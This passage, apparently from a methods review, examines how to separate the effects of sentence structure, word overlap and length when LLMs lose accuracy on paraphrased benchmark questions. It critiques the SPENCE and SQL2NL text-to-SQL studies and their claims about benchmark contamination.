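Length could hide part of a paraphrase drop in the same way. If far paraphrases were usually shorter and the model did better on short questions, the unadjusted gap would understate how much the new structure hurts performance.

### Residual confounding

Adjustment often removes only part of a confounder's effect. The rest is called residual confounding, and wide strata are one cause of it. Suppose a stratum covers Jaccard scores from 0.0 to 0.2, with near paraphrases averaging 0.17 and far ones averaging 0.09. If accuracy rises by half a point for each 0.01 of overlap, the near paraphrases will lead by 4 points within that stratum even if structure has no effect. Safarzadeh and colleagues used two overlap groups, both this wide, so variation inside them needs checking.

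The share of the bias that stratification removes can be calculated for a simple case. Assume that overlap is normally distributed, that the near and far groups' distributions differ only by a small shift, and that accuracy changes linearly with overlap. The share removed then equals the share of the variance in overlap that lies between strata. With strata of equal size, two remove about 64% of the bias (2/π), three remove 79%, and five remove 90%. A 12-point gap caused entirely by overlap would shrink to about 4 points with two strata and 1 point with five.

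Real overlap scores may not follow these assumptions, so the percentages are only a guide. A more direct check is to repeat the analysis with two, five and ten strata. If the gap keeps shrinking, overlap probably explains some of what remains.

Yu and colleagues describe the loss from wide categories as measurement error that the researcher adds to a measurement that may have had none. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* points out that splitting variables into categories can also produce an interaction where none exists. If the effect of structure appears to differ between high and low overlap, the difference should therefore be checked with overlap as a continuous score.

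Finer strata do not help when the measure is a poor proxy for the confound. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation over 120 days is 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, a noisy measure of temperature, reduces it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the correlation was still statistically significant after adjusting for the ratings in 92% of runs.

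Jaccard similarity is an imprecise measure of the changes that affect a model, because it counts the loss of "the" and the loss of a column name equally. If lost column names cause the errors and far paraphrases lose more of these names, a gap between near and far paraphrases can remain after adjustment for Jaccard similarity and look like an effect of structure.

All else being equal, larger samples make false positives more likely, because they make a small association left over after adjustment statistically significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 3,000 observations and unreliable measures, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one 48% of the time. Paraphrase tests with thousands of answers are therefore exposed to this error. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error in the calculation. A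 researcher can also measure the suspected cause more directly, for instance by counting the schema names that each paraphrase loses.

### Matching

Matching avoids wide strata by comparing individual paraphrases. For each question, the researcher pairs a near paraphrase with a far one that has almost the same overlap and length, for example a Jaccard score within 0.05 and a word count within 10%. The researcher leaves out paraphrases that have no match.

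Suppose this produces 200 pairs, one from each of 200 questions. In 30 pairs the model gets only the near paraphrase right, and in 18 it gets only the far one right. In the other 152 it gets both right or both wrong, so these pairs do not affect the difference. The matched gap is (30 − 18)/200, or 6 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below 0 to nearly 13 points, so these data would be compatible with no effect or a large one.

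Strict limits on what counts as an acceptable match leave fewer pairs, while loose ones allow differences in overlap to remain. Reporting the average overlap and length on each side after matching helps readers see whether the pairs are alike.

The matched pairs may also be unusual. Most heavily restructured questions have low overlap, so the ones that can be matched tend to be those whose writer kept the original vocabulary. The gap measured on these pairs may not apply to other heavily restructured questions.

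Paraphrases matched on overlap and length can still differ in other ways. The rank 3 and rank 8 paraphrases of the singers question would meet the overlap limit, with scores of 0.29 and 0.25, and a looser length limit would accept their 12 and 14 words. But the rank 8 paraphrase asks for a number instead of a list, so answers marked wrong for that reason would count as an effect of structure.

### A regression model

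Regression uses all the paraphrases and can adjust for several measures at once. A suitable model for right and wrong answers is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + u + b₁S + b₂J + b₃L

p is the probability that the model answers a paraphrase correctly, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. S is the structural distance between the paraphrase and the original, J is their Jaccard similarity, and L is the logarithm of the ratio of the paraphrase's length to the original's. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ describe how the log odds change with each measure when the other two stay the same. The term a is a constant, and u is a separate adjustment for each question, positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones.

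The question term matters because much of the variation in correctness usually comes from the questions rather than their wording. Srikanth and colleagues split the variance of correctness into the average variance among paraphrases of the same question and the variance in accuracy between questions. The first part equals (1 − consistency)/2. For a model with 80% accuracy and a consistency of 0.9, it is 0.05 out of a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so about 31% of the variance is within questions and 69% is between them.

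The usual version of this regression assumes that the question terms are random draws unrelated to S, J and L. That may be false, since short originals tend to have lower Jaccard scores after a single replacement and may also be easier to answer. One remedy is to subtract each question's average from its paraphrases' scores, so that the coefficients reflect only differences between paraphrases of the same question. Another is conditional logistic regression, which only compares wordings of the same question, but questions that the model answers correctly in every wording or in none don't affect its estimates.

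Fitting the model to paraphrases alone is safer. An original has a structural distance of 0, a Jaccard score of 1 and a log length ratio of 0, while the paraphrases may all have Jaccard scores below 0.4. If the originals were included, these outlying points could determine most of the slope, and the estimated effect of overlap would include any advantage of the original wording, including memorisation.

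The effect of length may not be linear. A model could do worse both on paraphrases much longer than the original and on those much shorter. Separate terms for lengthening and shortening allow for this.

### Collinearity and interactions

Structural distance, overlap and length often change together (collinearity), and the regression can separate their effects only from paraphrases in which they vary separately. Other things being equal, if structure and overlap have a correlation of −0.9, the standard error of the structure coefficient is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of −0.5, it is about 1.15 times as large.

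When the measures are strongly collinear, a statistically insignificant coefficient for structure is weak evidence that structure has no effect. Small changes to the data may also move the apparent effect from one measure to the other. Better paraphrases are the most effective solution, especially ones that change only a question's structure or only its vocabulary.

Comparing only grammatical categories in the trees also reduces collinearity, because a synonym then changes the Jaccard score but not the structural distance.

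A product term, S × J, tests whether the effect of structure depends on overlap. However, an interaction in log odds is different from one in percentage points. In case B of the worked example, far paraphrases lose 6 points at both levels of overlap, so there is no interaction in percentage points. A logistic regression would still need an interaction term to fit these figures exactly, because the loss from 80% to 74% multiplies the odds by 0.71, while the loss from 60% to 54% multiplies them by 0.78.

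### Odds ratios and predicted probabilities

Researchers often fit a regression without word overlap, then add it and see how much the coefficient for structure changes. This comparison can mislead in a logistic regression because the coefficients correspond to odds ratios, which can change when a variable is added even if that variable is not a confounder.

Take a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with one near and one far paraphrase. The accuracies are invented:

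| Questions | Near | Far | Gap | Odds ratio, far to near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 0.25 |
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 0.25 |
| All | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 0.29 |

Difficulty cannot be a confounder here, because near and far paraphrases have the same mix of easy and hard questions. The gap is 30 points with or without adjustment. But adding difficulty to the model changes the odds ratio from 0.29 to 0.25, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that adjustment had revealed a stronger effect of structure. The same change of scale can also hide real confounding, if it makes the coefficient larger while removing the confounding from overlap makes it smaller.

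Predicted probabilities avoid this problem. After fitting the model, the researcher predicts each paraphrase's probability of a correct answer twice, once with structural distance set to a small value and once with it set to a large value, keeping overlap, length and the question term unchanged. The researcher then averages each set of predictions. The difference between the two averages is the adjusted gap in percentage points, which can be compared with the unadjusted gap.

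Both distances should occur in the data at most levels of overlap. If no heavily restructured paraphrase has a Jaccard score above 0.3, a prediction for one with a score of 0.6 depends only on the formula.

### Rerunning the same wording

A model may give different answers to the same question, because many systems choose words partly at random. A researcher who doesn't measure this variation may mistake it for an effect of the paraphrase.

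Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording. Between two runs of the same wording, 18% of the results (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) will change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 24% of results change between the original and a paraphrase, only the extra 6 points can be due to wording.

Random variation does not bias the paraphrase drop in this way, because changes in both directions cancel out on average. But it creates a false drop if the researcher paraphrases only the questions that the model got right. The model above would be expected to answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly on its first run. On a second run with the same wording, it would answer about 81 of those 90 correctly, so its accuracy on them would appear to drop from 100% to 90% without any paraphrasing.

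In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) measured a rerun baseline for product recommendations. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search for recommendations such as the best customer-management software, then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the sets of brands in two answers. Their scores therefore measure overlap between answers, not questions. Two runs of the same prompt scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on average, depending on the model and its settings. Prompts that differed only in a synonym or in sentence form scored 0.29.

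Identical prompts scored well below 1, so measuring the effect of rewording against a perfect score would have made it look much larger than it was. However, Jack and colleagues took the baseline from a separate set of 50 prompts, while the reworded set started from about 20, so part of the difference could come from the prompts themselves. Rerunning the same originals and paraphrases being compared would remove that uncertainty.

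Switching off random sampling reduces the variation but may not eliminate it. Jack and colleagues cite earlier work in which commercial models gave different results for identical prompts even at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimises randomness. Safarzadeh and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for their main results and found the same general trend when they repeated the test at zero with two models.

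A good design runs each wording, including the original, several times and averages its results. Averaging five runs cuts the variance from random sampling to a fifth. The regression can use the number of correct answers out of five, with a term for each paraphrase, because five runs of one paraphrase are not equivalent to one run each of five paraphrases.

### Resampling by question

Ten paraphrases of a question also provide less information than ten separate questions, because if the question is easy for a model, the model will probably answer most of the paraphrases correctly. In the example with 80% accuracy and a consistency of 0.9, 69% of the variance is between questions, so 1,000 answers to 100 questions with ten paraphrases each would estimate average accuracy only about as precisely as 139 independent answers. A confidence interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would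 be much too narrow.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can take this into account. For a test with 100 questions, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the set, allowing the same question to be drawn more than once.
2. Include the original, all the paraphrases and all the reruns for each question drawn.
3. Repeat the whole analysis, including any matching or regression, and record the adjusted gap.
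4. Do this at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Jack and colleagues resampled whole groups of related prompts for this reason. Their interval for the similarity of answers to lightly reworded prompts was 0.22 to 0.36, entirely below the range of their rerun baseline.

Keeping each original question with its paraphrases when resampling also preserves the direct comparison between them, so a question that is hard in every wording adds little noise to the paraphrase drop. Where many questions use the same database or passage, the researcher should resample whole databases or passages, since a confusing column name could affect every question that depends on it.

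## Paraphrased database questions: the SPENCE and SQL2NL studies

Two studies from overlapping teams at Oracle tested language models on paraphrased database questions. In both, accuracy fell by 10 points or more on Spider, the oldest benchmark, and by much less on BIRD, the newest. *SQL2NL* (2025) measured how much longer the paraphrases were than the originals. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length or word overlap explained the fall in accuracy.

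### How SPENCE works

Safarzadeh and colleagues used the development sets of four text-to-SQL benchmarks. Spider and BIRD contain single questions. SParC and CoSQL contain conversations, so they paraphrased only the last question in each and left the earlier turns unchanged. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give GPT-5 the database schema and the reference query, and ask for ten differently worded questions that describe what the query returns.
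2. Calculate the tree edit distance between each paraphrase and the original, and rank the paraphrases from 1 (closest) to 10 (furthest).
3. Discard paraphrases whose embedding similarity to the original is below a threshold chosen by hand.
4. Have the model under test write a query for the original and for each remaining paraphrase, and score the results by execution accuracy.
5. At each rank, compare accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on the originals of the same questions.

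They tested six models released in 2024 and 2025. Four were from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B) and two from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B).

For the first step, the prompt that Safarzadeh and colleagues print contains only the schema and the SQL query, although a diagram of the method shows GPT-5 receiving the original question too. If GPT-5 received only this prompt, it was describing the reference query rather than rewording the original question. For example, a BIRD question about an elementary school district became a question about schools with "a DOC value of 52". The correct query needs the DOC column and the code 52, so the paraphrase gives the model being tested part of the answer.

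The third step leaves gaps, mostly for short questions. The comparison within a rank is still fair because it uses the same questions in both wordings. But the questions at rank 10 may differ slightly from those at rank 2, which could affect the trend across ranks.

### Results on the four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Released | Accuracy under paraphrase | Mean tau, all ranks | Mean tau, ranks 3–10 |
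|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | Falls from rank 1; every model loses more than 10 to 15 points by ranks 8–10 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| SParC | June 2019 | Steady or slightly higher at first, falls from rank 4; some losses exceed 10 to 15 points | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | Slightly higher at first, falls from about rank 6; smaller losses than on Spider | −0.71 | −0.64 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | Close to the originals at every rank | −0.35 | −0.37 |

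Tau is Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Here it compares every pair of ranks. A pair is concordant if the model did better at the more distant rank, relative to the originals, and discordant if it did worse. For n ranks,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Ten ranks make 45 pairs. GPT-4o mini's tau of −0.91 on Spider means it did worse at the more distant rank in 43 pairs and better in the other 2.

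Tau measures how consistently accuracy falls with rank, not by how much. A model would have a tau of −1 whether it lost 0.1 points or 2 points with each rank. A model that lost 15 points on every paraphrase, regardless of rank, would have a tau of about 0. The small losses on BIRD are therefore better evidence of stability than its tau.

Accuracy on BIRD may also fall slightly with distance. All six models had a negative tau on BIRD, from −0.47 to −0.11, although the 95% confidence interval included zero for five of them.

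Safarzadeh and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the ten pairs of rank and accuracy change 100 times. This shows how much tau depends on individual ranks, but not how much it would change with a different set of questions. Even so, some intervals are wide. Safarzadeh and colleagues describe the decline on the three older benchmarks as statistically significant with ranks 1 and 2 left out, but the intervals for one model on SParC and two on CoSQL then include zero.

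### Whether length explains the decline

Safarzadeh and colleagues first considered whether the more distant paraphrases were harder because they were longer. They plotted the distribution of question lengths at ranks 1, 5 and 10 for each benchmark. The curves were similar, with a slight shift towards longer questions at rank 10. They called the differences "minute" but reported no average lengths or statistical test.

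Judging by the plots, length is unlikely to explain most of the decline between rank 1 and rank 10. Length shifts only slightly, so each added word would have to be very damaging to produce a 10-point decline.

These comparisons are only among paraphrases, so they don't rule out an effect of length on the drop in accuracy from the original questions. If paraphrases at every rank were three words longer than the originals, the three curves would still look the same. On Spider, accuracy is already lower at rank 1 than on the originals, and added length could explain some of that loss.

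Similar distributions can also hide differences in length within questions, if the rank 10 paraphrase is longer than the rank 1 paraphrase for some questions and shorter for others. A regression that includes each paraphrase's change in length would detect this.

### Whether word overlap explains the decline

Paraphrases that differed more from the original in structure also shared fewer words with it. Jaccard similarity was highest at rank 1 and lowest at rank 10, with moderate separation between them. To check whether word overlap explained the decline, Safarzadeh and colleagues split the paraphrases into two groups, with Jaccard scores of 0.0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, and calculated tau within each.

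They reasoned that if vocabulary alone caused the decline, accuracy should be stable across ranks once overlap was similar. It still fell in both groups. In their example, GPT-4o mini, accuracy declined within each group as it did for all paraphrases together. They concluded that the trend was driven by structure rather than vocabulary.

The check rules out the explanation that far paraphrases do worse only because more of them belong to the low-overlap group. It doesn't show how much of the decline is due to overlap. Overlap could also still confound the results within each group, because each group covers a wide range of overlap.

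Tau is also a poor statistic for this purpose because it ignores the size of the decline. Suppose accuracy fell by 12 points from rank 1 to rank 10 overall but by only 4 points within each group. Overlap would then account for most of the decline, yet tau could be −0.9 in both analyses. Reporting the loss in points within each group for all six models would be more informative.

In the singers question, losing a single word may have mattered more than the overlap score suggests. The original asks for "distinct" countries, and DISTINCT is also the SQL keyword that removes repeated rows. The paraphrases at ranks 3 and 9 say "unique" and the one at rank 4 says "different". For all three, the model left out DISTINCT, so its query returns each country once for every singer over 20 from there.

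The loss of the word "distinct" may have caused these errors, which would make the cause lexical even though the paraphrases also differ in structure. But the model used DISTINCT correctly for the rank 8 paraphrase, which asks how many "unique" countries there are. Changing only the word "distinct" in the original question would show whether it matters.

### Whether the paraphrases lost table and column names

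Safarzadeh and colleagues also considered schema linking, the step in which a model matches words in the question to tables and columns. Spider's questions may depend more on such matches than BIRD's, so paraphrasing could reduce performance more on Spider. They inspected several cases, without saying how many, in which a model succeeded on the original question and failed on a paraphrase, and found no failures of schema linking.

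One of their examples is the BIRD question about elementary school districts. It asks for the average number of schools that opened each month in Alameda County in 1980. They list the model's queries for nine paraphrases as failures. The errors in those queries are as follows:

| Rank | Error in the generated query |
|---|---|
| 1 | Counts schools but does not divide by 12 |
| 3 | Counts schools but does not divide by 12 |
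| 4 | Divides the proportion of schools that opened in 1980 by 12 |
| 5 | Averages the opening dates |
| 6 | Counts schools but does not divide by 12 |
| 7 | Averages only over months in which a school opened |
| 8 | Leaves out Alameda County |
| 9 | Divides by 12 instead of 12.0 |
| 10 | Does not divide by 12, counts only active schools, and looks for code 52 in the wrong column |

Safarzadeh and colleagues attribute the rank 9 failure to the way the query selects the year. The query for the original question extracts the year with the date function STRFTIME, while the query for the paraphrase uses LIKE to find dates that match the pattern "1980%". They warn that LIKE may fail if the dates don't start with the year.

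That is probably not the cause. STRFTIME also normally needs dates that start with the year. The original query worked, so the dates are presumably in that format, and both methods would select the same schools.

The division is a more likely cause. SQLite, the database system that runs these queries, drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, as a tutorial from Coddy explains. If 30 schools opened, dividing by 12.0 gives 2.5 but dividing by 12 gives 2. The two results agree only when the number of schools is a multiple of 12. The model interpreted the question correctly but made a programming error, which it might also have made on another run of the original wording.

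The rank 10 failure looks like a broken schema link. The paraphrase says "Department code 52", and the model searched for 52 in the DOCType column instead of DOC. The other paraphrases did not lead to this error, even those that also avoided the name DOC. So schema linking explains few of these failures, but it can't be ruled out completely.

Most of the nine queries miscalculated a monthly average. The rank 1 paraphrase keeps the phrase "monthly average" from the original, but the model's query still left out the division. Neither low overlap nor an unusual structure obviously explains this error. Because Safarzadeh and colleagues selected cases where the original succeeded, and ran the models with random sampling, some of these failures may be due to chance.

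### Whether GPT-5's style explains the decline

GPT-5 wrote all the paraphrases, so the decline could also be specific to that model's paraphrases. GPT-5 might have an unusual style, or its training data might have included the benchmarks. Safarzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the Spider test with paraphrases from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

| Model tested | Originals | Rank 10 paraphrases | Drop |
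|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.05% | 69.11% | 7.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.41% | 68.42% | 8.0 points |
| o3-mini | 76.37% | 70.20% | 6.2 points |

Accuracy again fell steadily with rank, so the trend doesn't depend on GPT-5. Safarzadeh and colleagues describe the slopes as comparable. But accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points at rank 10, whereas with GPT-5's paraphrases every model lost more than 10 points by ranks 8 to 10. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend partly on the source of the paraphrases, for reasons that could include length, vocabulary and changes of meaning.

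Replacing the model that wrote the paraphrases also doesn't test the effect of the prompt. Both models wrote their questions from the reference query, so any effect of that method would appear in both sets of paraphrases.

### The SQL2NL study

In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) introduced the method that SPENCE later used to write paraphrases. They generated ten paraphrases for each of 1,000 questions from Spider but didn't rank them by distance, so their results average over near and far paraphrases.

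| Model | Originals | Paraphrases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 points |

Each model answered paraphrases it had written itself. Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than the other Llama models and may be worse both at describing a query in words and at answering a question. Its drop of 20.4 points could reflect either weakness. Testing all four models on one shared set of paraphrases would show which models handle rewording better.

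The paraphrases were longer than the originals. On Spider, the average length rose 21%, from 12.4 to 15.0 tokens, and the study did not adjust for this difference.

The results on BIRD suggest that length is not the main cause. The average question grew from 14.5 to 18.5 tokens, or 27%, but accuracy fell much less than on Spider. For Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted average of the accuracies the study reports for different kinds of query fell by about 2.1 points, from 55.3% to 53.2%. If each added token lowered accuracy equally on both benchmarks, accuracy should have fallen more on BIRD than on Spider.

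Sentence structure follows the same pattern. The researchers calculated a grammatical similarity score from the number of subtrees and the parts of speech in each sentence. The average was 0.70 on Spider and 0.65 on BIRD, so the BIRD paraphrases were, if anything, further from their originals. The measure is crude, because two sentences can have the same number of subtrees and the same parts of speech but very different structures.

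The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, which weakens these comparisons. In the SQL2NL study, Safarzadeh and colleagues expected paraphrases written from the reference query to help most when the original question was vague or badly worded. If BIRD has more such questions, clearer wording could have offset the damage from added length and kept the overall drop small.

They found some support for their view that the paraphrases made schema linking easier. They counted schema errors (missing or extra tables and columns) in the generated queries, then divided the error rate among wrong queries by the rate among correct ones. The average ratio was 9.9 for paraphrases and 13.7 for originals. This does not prove that wrong queries contained fewer schema errors, because a higher error rate among correct queries would also lower the ratio.

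### Sorting questions

Much of the Spider drop came from questions whose reference query contained ORDER BY, the SQL command that sorts results, for example to find the oldest singer or the three largest stadiums. On these questions, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 74.8% to 46.8%, a drop of 27.9 points. On all other questions, it fell from 77.8% to 72.5%, or 5.2 points. Questions with ORDER BY made up 22% of the total but accounted for about 60% of the overall drop.

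A general weakness with long or unfamiliar wording would not obviously affect sorting questions five times as much as others. Sorting questions may be affected more because they can often be answered by more than one reasonable query. To find the cheapest product, for example, a model can sort products by price and keep the first row, or find the lowest price and return every product at that price. These two methods give different results when there is a tie, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SQLStructEval*, a study of the different queries that models write for the same question.

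A paraphrase that asks "which products" instead of "which product" could lead a model to use the second method, and the score would then be wrong if the reference query returns one row. Neither overlap nor length would measure this effect of wording well. Nobody has tested whether it explains the results.

On BIRD, accuracy on sorting questions rose under paraphrase, from 35.6% to 37.3%. The two benchmarks therefore differ most on these questions, and any explanation of the difference should account for this.

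### Several attempts at each question

The SQL2NL study also measured Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. If c of n generated queries are correct, Pass@K for that question is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K queries from n. For a question with one correct query out of ten, Pass@1 is 0.1, Pass@5 is 0.5 and Pass@10 is 1.

The researchers had GPT-4o mini answer each original Spider question ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and compared the results with one attempt at each of ten paraphrases.

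| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same original, repeated | 76.0% | 78.6% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Different paraphrases | 67.1% | 76.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The model scored 8.9 points lower on paraphrases than on the original questions when it had one attempt, but higher on paraphrases when it had five or ten. For at least 3.3% of the questions, it wrote a correct query for at least one paraphrase but not in ten attempts at the original.

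So some paraphrases caused the model to fail and others helped it succeed. Like the similar result from Faghih and colleagues, this is evidence against memorisation being the whole explanation.

There are two reasons for caution. Ten different questions produce more varied queries than repeated attempts at an original question, which tend to produce the same error, so the different questions have more chances of producing a correct query. Some paraphrases may also contain information that the original lacked, because they describe the reference query.

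The gain is also hard to use, because a user would need to know which of the ten queries was correct. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly does not treat Pass@K as a practical substitute for getting the query right the first time.

### The inference to contamination

In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh and colleagues argue that the declines indicate contamination. Spider, which has been public the longest and which models are therefore most likely to have seen in training, shows the steepest decline. BIRD, the newest, shows almost none. They argue that a general weakness with paraphrases or complex questions should affect all four benchmarks similarly. If such a weakness caused the declines, BIRD should not be the most stable, because it has the most complex databases.

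SPENCE defines a contaminated benchmark as one where accuracy is unusually stable on close paraphrases and falls sharply on distant ones. SParC and CoSQL fit this definition better than Spider, where accuracy falls from rank 1 onward. An early fall could also come from memorization, if the model relied on the exact wording of the question. But if both early and late falls count as signs of contamination, the shape of the curve provides little evidence for it.

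The argument from release dates depends mainly on comparing BIRD with three older benchmarks, Spider, SParC and CoSQL. Those three came out within 13 months of each other and had the same lead author, Tao Yu. BIRD came from a different team three and a half years later. Any other difference between BIRD and the older benchmarks could therefore explain the result.

One of several such differences is that BIRD supplies a written hint with each question and Spider does not, as noted in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which used both benchmarks. If the question is reworded but the hint is not, the model still receives some of the information in its original wording. SPENCE appears to have included these hints, since Safarzadeh and colleagues trace the code 52 in the Alameda example to one.

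The usual errors on Spider and BIRD also differ. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) describes the main difficulty on Spider as combining SQL operations correctly, and on BIRD as connecting the question to a large and realistic database. Paraphrases that name the right column should help more with BIRD's difficulty than with Spider's. Some of BIRD's reference queries are also wrong, and a paraphrase written from a wrong query may match it better than the original question does.

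FIBEN, a third benchmark in the SQL2NL study, also complicates the argument. Its questions are about a financial database with 41 tables. It was released in 2020, less than a year after CoSQL and about three years before BIRD. The study's figures imply a drop of about 3.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B, closer to BIRD's 2.1 than to Spider's 10.2. The estimate is imprecise because FIBEN has only about 250 questions. FIBEN may also be less common in training data than Spider, but in that case release date would be a poor measure of exposure.

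BIRD was public before any of the six SPENCE models came out, so they may have been trained on it too. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that, after the format was standardised, 4.2% to 5.6% of the queries that several 2024 models wrote for BIRD exactly matched the reference query. This low rate is evidence against large-scale memorisation of the queries but does not rule out less direct exposure. Some exact matches would also occur by chance, because a simple question may have only one obvious query.

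Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge most of this uncertainty. They describe the link with release dates as correlational, and note that older benchmarks may differ in difficulty, annotation style and other properties, and that tau does not establish why accuracy falls. They are less cautious in the abstract in the conference proceedings, where they write that Spider has "the highest likelihood of training leakage" and that BIRD "appears largely uncontaminated". The results don't support such a firm conclusion. Lunardi and colleagues also saw larger losses on older benchmarks, but their correlation was not statistically significant.

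A comparison with new questions would be more direct. Safarzadeh and colleagues cite Federico Ranaldi and others (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on Termite, a new dataset it had presumably not seen, than on Spider. But the two datasets may also differ in difficulty, which could explain the gap. Applying the SPENCE procedure to both would help, because it would compare the declines on seen and presumably unseen questions.

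### Newer models

More recent work shows that paraphrases still affect text-to-SQL models, but it doesn't repeat the checks for length and overlap. *VCoT-SQL* (2026) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on Dr.Spider, a benchmark of altered Spider questions and databases. The models had received extra training on questions from Spider and BIRD. On nine sets of altered questions, their average accuracy fell by 9.9 to 11.6 percentage points, with the largest drop from 85.8% to 74.2%.

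These drops are similar to those in the SQL2NL study, even though these models were trained specifically for the task. Their training questions came from Spider's training set, which uses different databases from the test questions. A model could therefore become used to Spider's typical phrasing without seeing the test questions, and lose accuracy when the phrasing changes. The SPENCE results are compatible with this explanation, which falls between memorisation and a general weakness. It is hard to isolate here because the models may also have seen the test questions in earlier training.

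Zhou and colleagues tested newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, on paraphrases of 200 Spider questions that they had checked by hand. They had each model write ten queries for every wording and identified the most common structure among them. At least one paraphrase changed that structure for 90% of the questions with GPT-5 mini and for 19.5% with Gemini 3 Pro.

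Queries with different structures can return the same correct result, so these figures do not measure how much accuracy drops under paraphrase. They also include random variation, which Zhou and colleagues did not separate out by rerunning the same wording as a baseline.

A second test kept the question the same and changed only the order in which the tables and columns appeared in the prompt. The most common structure then changed for 64% of questions with GPT-5 mini and 6.5% with Gemini 3 Pro. Much of GPT-5 mini's sensitivity therefore has little to do with the wording of the question, although paraphrasing had a larger effect than reordering on every model.

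The models that SPENCE tested also perform well below the best current systems. *SALUS* (2026), which examines errors in text-to-SQL benchmarks, reports that leading systems now score above 80% on BIRD, compared with about 55% for Llama 3.3 70B in the SQL2NL study. Safarzadeh and colleagues did not test systems built specifically for SQL and suggest doing so in future work.

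## Observational studies on other tasks

Studies of other tasks have also compared accuracy with the length, overlap or predictability of a question. They mostly measured these features as they occurred, rather than varying one while keeping the others fixed. Such comparisons can show which features go with errors but not which cause them. One study, on logic puzzles, also deliberately made the wording less predictable without changing the logic. A pattern found across benchmarks may not hold across the questions in one benchmark, or across the paraphrases of one question.

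### Drops across benchmarks

Lunardi and colleagues compared six whole benchmarks, which tested science, general knowledge, reading and common sense. They used 34 models with about half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. The researchers took the option with the highest probability as each model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

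For each model and benchmark, they built 1,000 versions of the test, each time picking one of the six wordings of every question at random. They compared the model's score on the original questions with the middle half of its 1,000 scores. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 28 models scored above that range on the originals, five within it and one below. If the original wording were no easier than the paraphrases, only eight or nine of the 34 models should have scored above it.

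The number of models that did better on the original questions doesn't show how large the drop was. With thousands of questions, the 1,000 scores barely differ. Suppose a test has 14,000 questions, and the wording matters for a fifth of them, which a model has an even chance of getting right each time. The middle half of the scores would span only about a quarter of a percentage point, so a model that lost 0.2 points would count as doing better on the originals.

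The average size of the drop is unclear. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On the original questions, it ranged from 53% on MMLU, HellaSwag and RACE to 71% on SciQ. The 54% could be a simple mean of the six benchmarks or a mean weighted by their number of questions. The simple mean for the original questions is 59%, which would make the drop about 5 points. The weighted mean is 55%, which would make it about 1 point or less. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, 14 of 16 model settings lost accuracy on one set of questions. The changes ranged from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 3.2, with an average loss of 2.7.

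The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the ranking on paraphrases was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than 5% of pairs of models changed places. This is partly because the models' average scores varied widely, from 24%, about what guessing would achieve, to 87%, and a change of a few points can reverse only models with similar scores. Individual answers were less stable. On average, a model failed to give the same answer to all six wordings for between 15% and 30% of the questions in a benchmark.

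Lunardi and colleagues did not compare accuracy with the paraphrases' length or word overlap, and one of their instructions may have affected both. They told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, a model must choose the right continuation of a passage, so completing a fragment could lengthen the passage and leave no unfinished sentence for the correct option to continue.

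The correlation of −0.33 between a benchmark's release date and the number of models that did better on its original wording is based on six benchmarks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.90 to 0.66, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or moderately positive. Release dates are also a poor test of contamination here because all six benchmarks came out before any of the models, between April 2017 and September 2020, so any of the benchmarks could have been in the training data.

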